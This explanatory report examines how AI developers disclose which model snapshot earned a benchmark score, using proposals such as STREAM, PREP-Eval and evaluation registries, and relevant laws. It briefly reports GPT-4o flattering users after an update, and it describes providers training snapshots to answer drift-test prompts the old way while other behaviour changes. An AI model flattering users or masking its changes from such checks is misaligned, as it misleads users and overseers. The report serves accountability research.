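Nobody can test two snapshots for equivalence without knowing which one earned the published score. A launch post that gives only a product name and a percentage leaves this out. To detect a mismatch, a reader needs the developer to state four things beside the score:

- which snapshot it tested, and whether customers get the same one
- the safeguards, harness, tools, reasoning effort and attempts per task, and where these differ from the product's
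- how many variants and full runs it tried before choosing this result
- when it ran the test, and what it has changed in the product since

For Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, this might read "55%, released April snapshot, safety filter on, plain harness, medium effort, one attempt per task, only run, tested 14 April, no changes since." The developer already has this information, and it fits on a line or two. Several groups have proposed standards that cover parts of it, but none of those described here covers all of it.

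### STREAM's rule on the tested version

The most direct rule about versions comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard with 28 criteria for the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that could help someone make a weapon, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point.

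Under item 3(i), the developer has to, at a minimum, state which instances of the model it tested and label each evaluation with the instance used. The standard's sample text does this for an invented model called Apex 2.7, giving a timestamp for a near-final version and another for the final one.

The developer must also say whether any tested instance was identical to the version it deployed. In the sample text, the final Apex 2.7 was identical to the public release and the near-final one wasn't. Readers of the Llama 4 Maverick announcement lacked this information.

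For each instance, the developer then has to say whether all the product's safeguards were active or only some. A separate item, 3(ii), covers what the safeguards were and whether the testers tried to get around them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the version with safeguards did better on two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 system card. They suggest that the extra training used to stop a model from refusing may also make it less capable. Readers therefore can't safely assume that a model without safeguards will score higher.

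The last requirement applies only if the developer never tested the deployed version. To earn the full point, the developer must estimate how much more or less capable the deployed version is than the tested one. No established method exists, so the standard accepts any reasonable one. The developer could run both versions on a benchmark that neither has mastered, or describe how their training differed. A brief description in words is enough.

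That makes the last requirement rather weak. In the earlier example of dangerous laboratory skills, Larch's developer could test only the January snapshot, report its score of 31% and add that the April release is "somewhat more capable". The developer could get full marks, but a reader still wouldn't know whether the released model was over the 50% limit. A measured difference between the two versions, with a confidence interval, would be much more useful.

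A developer gets credit only for what a single document contains, so details it published elsewhere don't count. This rule would have helped readers of o1's system card, because only the web version named the tested snapshots.

Item 3(iii) requires developers to disclose the prompts, tools, harness and sampling method. In the sample text, the testers allowed 16,384 tokens per response, twice the product's usual limit, and 120 seconds instead of 30. A customer could see from this that the model had more tokens and time in the test than in the product. But the standard requires developers to disclose only the test's limits, so a developer could leave out the product's limits without losing marks.

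Outside testers can follow the same rule. SecureBio, a biosecurity group two of whose staff helped create STREAM, states in a summary of its results that it tested pre-release checkpoints with the developer's biological content filter off. Readers therefore know that the scores don't measure the final model or its normal safeguards.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer that tests the wrong snapshot and admits it can get full marks. The standard also lets developers keep dangerous details out of a public report if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, likewise proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests, because publishing too much could help someone misuse a model. This is a good reason to withhold some test questions, but not a snapshot's name, which is almost useless to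 an attacker.

### What three safety reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the study measures how much of the standard they were already following.

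Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria in part or in full, and no report met the other seven. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the settings behind any of the scores.

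A test setting can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on virology troubleshooting questions that required picking one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier format had not shown. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers had no way of knowing that the format mattered.

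The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven companies, including on which model versions they tested. It records that Anthropic and OpenAI tested models without safety mitigations. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the entry on tested versions is "None mentioned".

These findings date from mid-2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. They sent draft assessments to the companies for comment, but acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

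### The audit of twelve benchmark papers

STREAM doesn't apply to ordinary scores for coding, mathematics or general knowledge. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed a short audit for such scores and applied it to twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and four are older sets of fixed questions. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

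| Field | What the audit looks for | Mean, agent benchmarks | Mean, fixed-question benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, test environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts, date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
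| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The paper for the original SWE-bench, which many developers now cite at launches, scored only 0.20. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute the low agent average to the harness field, which the fixed-question benchmarks don't have. Their own scores contradict this, because the agent average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without that field. Missing information about costs and failures explains the gap better.

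None of the eight agent papers fully identified the software environment in which the model worked. Several gave a tag, which is a name that the owner can later attach to different software. A digest would have been better because it is calculated from the software itself and changes whenever the software does. Tags and digests differ in much the same way as model aliases and fixed snapshots.

The audit is limited because one person scored the papers in a single pass, and because the papers came from benchmark creators, whose habits may differ from those of companies launching products. But every score of zero came from an omission, and the auditors found no false statements. They conclude that test software should record these details automatically, because reviewers can't check them if nobody writes them down.

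They therefore published a machine-readable form, with small patches that make two open-source agent programs fill it in after each run. The form has fields for the model's name, the date, the number of attempts, a fingerprint of the system prompt and the digest of the environment. A reader can look up the date in the provider's changelog and perhaps work out which snapshot an alias referred to that day. The accompanying checker catches missing fields and wrong data types but not implausible values. For example, it would accept a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 999, when typical values are between 0 and 2.

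The form has no field for whether the tested model is the released one. Meta could have filled in every field accurately for its experimental Maverick, and a reader would still have had to notice the word "Experimental" in the name and guess what it meant.

### Shared databases and official guidance

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system built by the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people interested in AI evaluation. The system has a common format for results and a public database covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record shows who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how they calculated the score. It can also include the model's individual answers.

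Contributors can't alter a record once the database has accepted it, so they have to publish a correction or retraction instead. The database also keeps conflicting results side by side, with metadata that shows why they differ. For example, it has two scores for Meta's early LLaMA 65B model on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another.

Individual answers can reveal faults that an average hides. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that a model called Pythia had scored zero on one reasoning benchmark because its recorded answers were blank. In their rerun, it produced answers and scored slightly above zero.

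The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results, so many fields are empty. Averaged across the 31 formats that feed into the database, every record names the model, but only 27% name the service that ran it and 23% give the temperature. The database's own format only partly supports ratings based on human votes, so Maverick's LMArena score would have been awkward to record.

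*Evaluation Cards*, the coalition's other project, turns these records into summaries for researchers and policymakers. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The project's website describes each missing field as what Reuel and colleagues call "a claim not made". It does not grade or penalise developers.

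To combine results, the project's software has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". This is useful for tidying up spelling, but "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot and "gpt-4" may have referred to several snapshots. Treating them as one model could hide the difference a reader is looking for.

A version number may not be enough to identify the model that was tested. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT had received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, called the August version, while Codex kept the previous one, called the July version. A score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" from that August is therefore ambiguous unless the tester also specifies the version's month or the product used.

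Official guidance is still voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft practices for benchmark evaluations, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in its July guidance for outside testers, which recommends always scoring answers in the same way. The July guidance covers both tuning the settings to find the most a model can do and testing to predict how a product will perform, which should resemble ordinary use as closely as is practical. A developer could follow the advice for either purpose, so readers need to know which purpose a test was meant to serve.

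### A completed disclosure for Llama 4 Maverick

The table below combines the fields from these standards and fills them in for Maverick's LMArena score, using what outsiders later learned.

| Field | Answer | What readers would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested snapshot | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | The score belongs to a model with its own name |
| Same as the release? | No | Anyone who downloads Maverick gets a different model |
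| How it differs | Tuned to appeal to human voters | The score may reflect style as well as ability |
| Estimated difference | 2nd place for the tested version, 32nd for the release | The release is much less popular with voters |
| Test | Votes between pairs of anonymous answers | The score measures preference, with no check on correctness |
| Safeguards and system prompt | Unknown | – |
| Variants tried | Unknown; researchers later attributed 27 private variants to Meta | Some of the lead may come from luck or selection |
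| Date of test | Before the release on 5 April 2025; the name suggests a snapshot from 26 March | The score can't describe later changes |

Filling in the second row alone would have prevented most of the confusion. Meta could have filled in the fourth row before the launch by privately testing the version it planned to release on LMArena, where about 1,200 votes would have given a rough rating. It may have done this and kept the result private. Nobody outside the company knows what all of its variants were.

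The form wouldn't have stopped a developer from lying, and it lets the developer decide what counts as "variants tried". Meta could have counted only the finalists for this release, or everything it had ever entered. A standard would have to define the term, for example as every snapshot of the same base model that the developer scored on that benchmark.

### When a later change should require disclosure

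A disclosure made on release day goes out of date when the product changes. European rules on AI refer to "material" or "substantial" changes, but Abraham and Bucknall object that they rarely say how large such a change has to be. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a set threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
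| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, search system, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have required Anthropic to log two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026: the lower default effort and the system-prompt instruction to keep messages short. The third was a bug, so only a capability or drift test could have caught it.

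New weights are missing from the list of components. A provider that points an alias at a new snapshot therefore has to disclose the change only if the capability or drift tests detect a large enough difference. Both tests could have missed the update that led GPT-4o to flatter its users, unless the drift prompts happened to include conversations that invite flattery. Requiring a log entry for every change of weights would be simpler, because the provider always knows when it changes them.

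Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds, which would be hard to set. For a model whose scores vary as much as Larch's, a three-point trigger based on single runs would produce constant false alarms, and averaging many runs would make every update more expensive to check.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers may tune their models to the trigger tests. If a provider knows the prompts, it can train each new snapshot to keep answering them in the old way while its other answers change. The drift test would then no longer measure drift, even though no single answer would be false. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. The component trigger is harder to evade by tuning because it depends on what the provider changed rather than on test scores. But outsiders can't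 see most of these changes and would have to trust the log.

### Which laws apply to benchmark scores

The recent AI laws mostly concern serious risks, so they barely address problems like an inflated coding score. Older consumer law covers ordinary performance claims but has no rules about model versions.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to document tests. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to record how they tested a model and what the results were, and to give regulators those records on request. This duty is broad enough to cover ordinary capability scores, but it doesn't require developers to publish the records or correct a misleading launch post, and some open-source models are exempt. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for "systemic risk", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Since August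 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules or give regulators misleading information up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act is less helpful on distinguishing versions of a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anything a developer does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the experimental and released Mavericks would probably count as one model. The guidelines also set a threshold, based on computing power, for when a modified model gets a new legal provider. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't help with changes to prompts, filters or routing.

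Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report describing the versions of a model they offer and how the safeguards differ between them. They must update the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe. According to the International Network's guidance, the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that the results should hold outside the test. A developer applying this strictly would struggle to rely on tests of an unreleased snapshot without explaining how it differed from the product. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

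California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, a phrase the act doesn't define. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role that outside evaluators played. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act might apply if a developer tested a weaker snapshot for biological risks and presented the result as the released model's, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot ranking.

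New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it largely follows California's approach. Like California's law, it addresses severe risks and does not cover ordinary benchmark scores. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

US consumer law is broader. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial claims, whatever the technology. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the underlying model to classify academic writing, and that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. Workado was selling the tool for blog posts and other everyday writing, so customers were relying on an accuracy figure that didn't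 apply to their use.

The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence and notify customers, but it did not include a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but breaking an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

| Rule | Covers ordinary capability scores? | What counts as a new version | Maximum penalty |
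|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, in records for regulators | Further training by the same developer usually doesn't create a new model | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | No | Report needs updating if a change materially undermines the safety case | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | No | A "substantially modified" version, undefined | $1 million per violation |
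| New York's RAISE Act | No | Similar to California's approach | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes, if the claim is deceptive | No set rule | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of it |

It is uncertain whether the FTC could have won a similar case over Maverick. The agency would have had to show that the announcement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. Meta could have pointed to the word "experimental" in the announcement, while the FTC could have pointed to the lack of any warning that the download was a different model.

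## Registering evaluations before they are run

Disclosure standards apply only to the scores a developer chooses to publish, so a developer can follow them and still hide bad results. Preregistration would make this harder, because the developer would have to list its tests before it knew the results.

| What the developer records in advance | What readers could then notice |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | A score from weights that customers don't get |
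| Benchmarks and their versions | Missing results |
| Harness and tools | A custom harness added after a poor first run |
| Reasoning effort | A later switch to a higher setting |
| Number of runs and how to combine them | The best run presented as the only one |
| Primary measure | A headline built on whichever score came out best |
| Publication date | A result that never appears |

No public registry for AI developers' own evaluations seems to exist yet. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that somebody will need to maintain a repository of preregistered evaluations, but they leave that job to others. A developer could already use a general site such as the Open Science Framework, which puts a date on any research plan.

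STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a mild version of preregistration. Under one item, a developer has to state which results would have changed its conclusion about a model's danger. For full credit, it also has to state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the item might give full credit to a developer that truthfully says it did not.

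### PREP-Eval, step by step

PREP-Eval (Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations) has six phases, and the evaluator files the plan at the end of phase 3. The right-hand column shows how a developer might test whether a new model, Larch 2, is better at programming than Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples.

| Phase | What the evaluator does | Larch 2 |
|---|---|---|
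| 1. Goals | States the purpose, the system under test and the criteria for success; lists resources and risks | Aims to measure the difference to within two points |
| 2. Design | Surveys the available tests, justifies a choice and specifies the analysis | Picks one benchmark, explains why, and decides to average five runs |
| 3. Plan | Writes a timetable, collects comments and preregisters | Files everything so far in a time-stamped repository |
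| 4. Data collection | Runs a pilot, then the full evaluation, and checks the data | Tries ten tasks, repairs a broken tool, records the repair and runs the rest |
| 5. Analysis | Explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and estimates the uncertainty | Calculates both averages and the margin of error |
| 6. Conclusions | Interprets the results, reviews the process, decides what to do next and completes the registration | Publishes a report beside the plan and explains every departure from it |

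Two features of PREP-Eval weaken its protection against mismatches. It asks evaluators to give the system's name and version "when available", so an entry for "Larch 2" might not identify a specific snapshot. It also lets them adjust the analysis plan in phase 5, after a first look at the data. A scientist who finds corrupted data needs that freedom, but a developer could use it to drop a measure with disappointing results. The final report has to explain the change, so readers could spot it if the original plan is public, but PREP-Eval also allows private registration.

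Carro and colleagues say the protocol is most useful when people will rely on the results as evidence, as in an audit. They think it is poorly suited to very short timelines and well-established routine evaluations, and that it may not cover everything a large lab does to evaluate a leading model. Launch benchmarks are often both rushed and routine. None of the paper's six worked examples involves a developer launching its own leading model.

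A little evidence suggests that registering evaluations helps. For *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine learning researchers tried a short template on a practice problem and then gave interviews. Several might have reported biased estimates of their model's performance if they hadn't followed the plan. An honest record can be untidy, however. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a project whose team registered its own rules for comparing prediction models, then logged 147 amendments, halted four defective launches and kept every negative result. An outsider would need patience to check a record like that, so a registry for developers should probably show important changes separately from small ones.

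### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Many researchers use language models as instruments, for example to label thousands of texts, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. A researcher who wants a particular answer can reword the prompt until the labels support it, which is a form of p-hacking. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because she can test prompts on the model before she files her plan.

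Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that a researcher commit to using a model that nobody can use yet. She settles her method on current models, then registers the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the registered method on it and reports the result.

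Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero, and the researchers counted a share of 3% or more as a false finding. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so they counted a result of 53% or more as false.

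The researchers tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations with different prompts, randomness settings and numbers of items per request. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding, they checked whether it did so again on the next model.

| Task | False findings | Not repeated on the next model | Share blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
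| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model did not do so on Grok.

Chance explains some of this success. If a model had judged the 100 pairs of diaries at random, it would have reached 53% about 31% of the time, so a second test would have eliminated about 69% of its false findings anyway. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached that threshold, and 12 of those 44 (27%) reached it again on the next model. A researcher who tuned her prompt on one model therefore gained almost no advantage on the next. The protocol depends on this, but it might block fewer false findings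 in a larger study, where random variation would be less likely to hide the effect of a prompt that biases every model.

Committing to a configuration in advance matters as well as waiting for a new model. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched for a good prompt could still have obtained a false finding. The protocol blocked at least 60% of false findings even when the researcher chose the configuration most likely to carry over. It detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

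### Preregistering experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, makes a related argument about studies that use AI agents in place of human participants, for example in economic games. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which gives psychologists some protection against endlessly searching for a desired result, but a new run with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies.

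To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have concluded that models anchor strongly, don't anchor at all, or shift their estimates away from the number.

On her proposed form, researchers give the exact model version, the full prompts and the generation settings. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If they plan to study several models, they have to name all of them in advance and report every one. They may change the design partway through, but only under rules they wrote beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

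Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks have less of this problem because fixed questions and standard scoring leave evaluators less to adjust. But evaluators can still adjust a lot through their choice of harness and settings.

### What carries over to developers

Both proposals are for researchers who use models, usually somebody else's, to answer a question. A developer scoring its own model, however, has the model before anyone else and can change the weights as well as the prompt. It also can't wait for the next release, since that is the model it wants to score.

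A developer can still commit before there is anything to tune against, but the questions would have to be new. It could register a model snapshot and its settings, then have someone else supply questions written after the registration date. This would also protect against contamination.

Vaccaro's form needs less adapting. Developers would use its field for pilot tests to report how many variants and runs they had already tried. Her rule about reporting every listed model would apply to every listed benchmark instead. But a developer can publish a launch post without anyone's approval, whereas researchers usually need a journal or conference to accept their work.

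### Leaderboard rules as partial registries

Leaderboard owners have some of the power that journals have, because they can refuse to list a score. Arena, the chatbot ranking formerly called LMArena, publishes its rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. As of October 2026, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. But developers can still withdraw unreleased models, where they have the most opportunity to be selective.

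Singh and colleagues wanted to ban developers from withdrawing ratings. Readers could then see all 27 of a developer's ratings and judge how unusual the highest one was. Developers might dislike exposing unfinished models, and some would do more of their testing elsewhere. Arena could reduce both problems by publishing the other variants' scores only after the release, under their codenames.

Singh and colleagues also wanted to cap the number of private variants. In the earlier example of 27 variants with 1,200 votes each, a cap of three would cut the winner's expected lead over the average variant from 36 points to about 15. The part of that lead due to real differences in quality would also shrink, from 25 points to about 11, so users would get a worse chatbot on average. Publishing every score seems better, because developers could still pick the best of many variants and readers would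 know the model was chosen that way.

Arena labels models "preliminary" if they were first tested anonymously. Readers can tell from the label that a score may partly reflect luck, but not how many variants the developer tried. Arena's rules also don't specify how many fresh votes a model needs before Arena removes the label.

Under a newer rule, a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. If Arena finds that the two models differ, it removes the score until it can test the public version. Meta couldn't truthfully have given that confirmation for the experimental Maverick. Arena doesn't explain in its rules how it would detect a difference, so it may depend on users noticing one, as they did with Maverick.

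Arena also publishes dated records of changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. On 12 July 2026, for example, it began calculating Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards only from votes cast since 1 July. Arena didn't explain why in the entry, but anyone who had saved the old scores could find out when and how the calculation changed.

### What happens when registration is voluntary

The closest evidence on voluntary registration of models comes from medicine. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease, and some use machine learning. Researchers usually build them from observational data, so medical journals' requirement to register trials doesn't apply, although the editors encourage registration.

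White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, found 928 such studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, registered between 2000 and March 2022. They estimate that about 27% led to a published model study within ten years. The registry doesn't show how many of the others failed, stalled or produced disappointing models, but without it nobody would have known that these studies were missing.

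The entries were often poor. Researchers listed 74 studies (7.9%) as already complete when they registered them, too late to prevent selective reporting. Of the 252 entries for new models that also mentioned validation (checking the model's predictions), fewer than half specified how the researchers would do it. Registration is also uncommon for this kind of study, and researchers who register voluntarily may be more careful than those who don't. A voluntary registry for AI developers would probably have the same gaps, and the developers with the most to hide could choose not to register.

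The journal *NEJM AI* will consider the results of a trial that uses an AI tool to answer a clinical question only if the researchers registered the trial in an approved database, according to Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2024). The rule applies to trials that began enrolling patients after 1 January 2025. It shows that journals can require registration for studies of AI, but it covers trials of medical care, so a company can still announce a benchmark score for the same tool without registering anything. Medical journals have also enforced their older registration rule unevenly.

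### One registry entry from filing to release

Suppose Larch's developer files this entry for Larch 2 on 1 June. The digest in the first row is calculated from the model's weights.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Digest ending 7c1e; same weights, system prompt and filters as the planned product |
| Benchmarks | Programming 1.0, mathematics 2.1 and law 1.3, all questions |
| Harness and effort | Plain harness with a code runner; medium effort, the product's default |
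| Runs | Five full runs, one attempt per task; report the average |
| Primary measure | Programming score |
| Earlier tests | Nine snapshots, one programming run each |
| Publication | All results on release day or 1 August, whichever comes first |
| If the snapshot changes | File an amendment, repeat every test and publish both sets |

The developer finishes the runs on 10 June and is unhappy with the law score. It trains the model further on legal documents, which produces a new snapshot with a digest ending in 90ab. On 15 June it files an amendment in which it gives the new digest, explains the change and discloses that it already knew the first results. It repeats the tests and releases the new snapshot on 1 July.

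| | First snapshot (7c1e) | Released snapshot (90ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (primary) | 62% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 71% | 70% |
| Law | 48% | 57% |

The developer has done nothing wrong by changing the snapshot, and lawyers will get a better product. Its headline programming score should be 60%, not 62%, even though chance could explain the difference. If it advertised 62%, readers could see from the registry entry that the score belonged to a snapshot with a different digest. If it led with law, they could see that programming was the primary measure. If it left out mathematics, they could see that the result was overdue. Somebody would have to compare the launch post with the entry to notice any of this, as with drug trials.

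| Manipulation | Would the entry expose it? |
|---|---|
| Using the first snapshot's score for the release | Yes, if the developer gives both digests truthfully |
| Leaving out a benchmark | Yes |
| Changing the primary measure after seeing the results | Yes |
| Publishing only the best of the five runs | Yes, if the developer has to submit every run |
| Secretly using maximum effort | No, though someone else's rerun might |
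| Testing privately and registering only a winner | No |
| Training on the benchmark's questions | No |
| Changing the product after release | No |

Registration limits the benefit of private testing, but it doesn't reveal whether private testing took place. If a developer privately ran 27 snapshots once each, all with a true average of 60%, the luckiest would score about 66%. If the developer then registered that snapshot and made five new runs, their average would probably fall back to around 60%. But a snapshot that happened to suit the benchmark's questions would keep that advantage in every new run. A dishonest developer could also repeat the five runs in secret until they produced a good average, then register the evaluation as if it hadn't started.

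### Trade secrets and sealed entries

Companies don't want rivals to learn from a registry that a new model is coming. A sealed entry would keep the plan private until release. The developer would write the entry but publish only its cryptographic hash, with the date. At release it would publish the entry itself, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors rejects a similar arrangement. Under its policy, *Clinical Trials*, a registration is inadequate if a device maker keeps it in a "lock box" until the device is approved. Trials are registered partly to tell patients which studies they could join and to prevent duplicated research, and a sealed entry does neither. These reasons matter less for a benchmark run that lasts a week and needs no patients, so a short seal is easier to defend for AI models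 than for devices.

Sealing plans creates a new opportunity for selection, because a developer could file ten and open only the one with good results. Thomas and colleagues discuss this problem in ordinary preregistration, noting that the registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF makes entries public after a set period. An AI registry would need to show how many sealed entries each developer had filed and open all of them by a fixed date, including those for models that were never released.

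### Speed, exploration and vague entries

Developers could also object that registration would delay a launch. PREP-Eval's full paperwork might, but the Larch 2 entry fits on half a page, and the developer could reuse most of it for the next model. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses preregistration partly to speed up its work. A developer could still release an urgent fix immediately if it marked the old scores as out of date.

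Some economists have argued that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because it is so easy to keep trying until one works. She also rejects the suggestion that sharing code is enough, because other people can use the code to reproduce the published run but can't see from it how many runs came first.

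Registration needn't restrict exploratory work. Developers test a model constantly while they train it, and registering every test would benefit nobody. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance which tests will guide development and which to save for the finished model. Developers would need to register only the second group. If an unplanned test produced a surprising result, the developer could publish it and label it as unplanned.

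Vague entries are a more serious weakness. A plan to test "leading coding benchmarks at appropriate settings" would allow almost any result. Data Colada, a research-methods blog whose writers designed AsPredicted, advises keeping a plan short and specifying exactly how the main analysis will work. The medical editors treat a registration with uninformative fields as inadequate. Thomas and colleagues want the rule for choosing a model to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. A registry could apply the same test to every field, rejecting "leading coding benchmarks" but accepting "SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks".

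Even precise entries don't remove the motive for inflating scores. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) accepts that registration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it doesn't change what scientists get rewarded for. AI developers still gain customers and investors from a high score, and they lose nothing by declining to register. They would have a reason to register if leaderboards refused to list unregistered scores or if large buyers ignored those scores.

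## Testing by independent parties

Even with a registry, readers depend on the developer to describe its tests truthfully. Outsiders can check some of its claims by rerunning a benchmark through the interface that customers use, testing a version that the developer provides before release, or auditing the developer's evaluation records.

Larch 2's first snapshot scored 62% on programming and its released snapshot scored 60%. Suppose the developer advertises 62%. Someone who reruns the benchmark on the public interface will get about 60%. That is too close to 62% to prove anything, but it measures what customers get. Someone who tested the first snapshot before release will confirm the 62% and may never learn that the developer replaced that snapshot. An auditor who reads the developer's logs will find both snapshots and the nine earlier ones, but will also have to inspect the live servers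 to know which snapshot customers are using.

| | Public rerun | Pre-release test | Audit of internal evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model it reaches | Whatever the provider serves that day | The version the developer supplies | Whatever the records describe |
| What it can establish | Whether the product earns the published score | What a model can do before anyone else can use it | How many variants and results the developer left out |
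| What it misses | Why the scores differ, and any later change | Whether the release is the same model | What customers get, unless the auditor also checks the live system |

Rerunning the benchmark on the publicly available model is the only sure way to test what customers get, and the results apply only to the day of the test. Even then, the tester has to assume that the provider treats them like any other customer.

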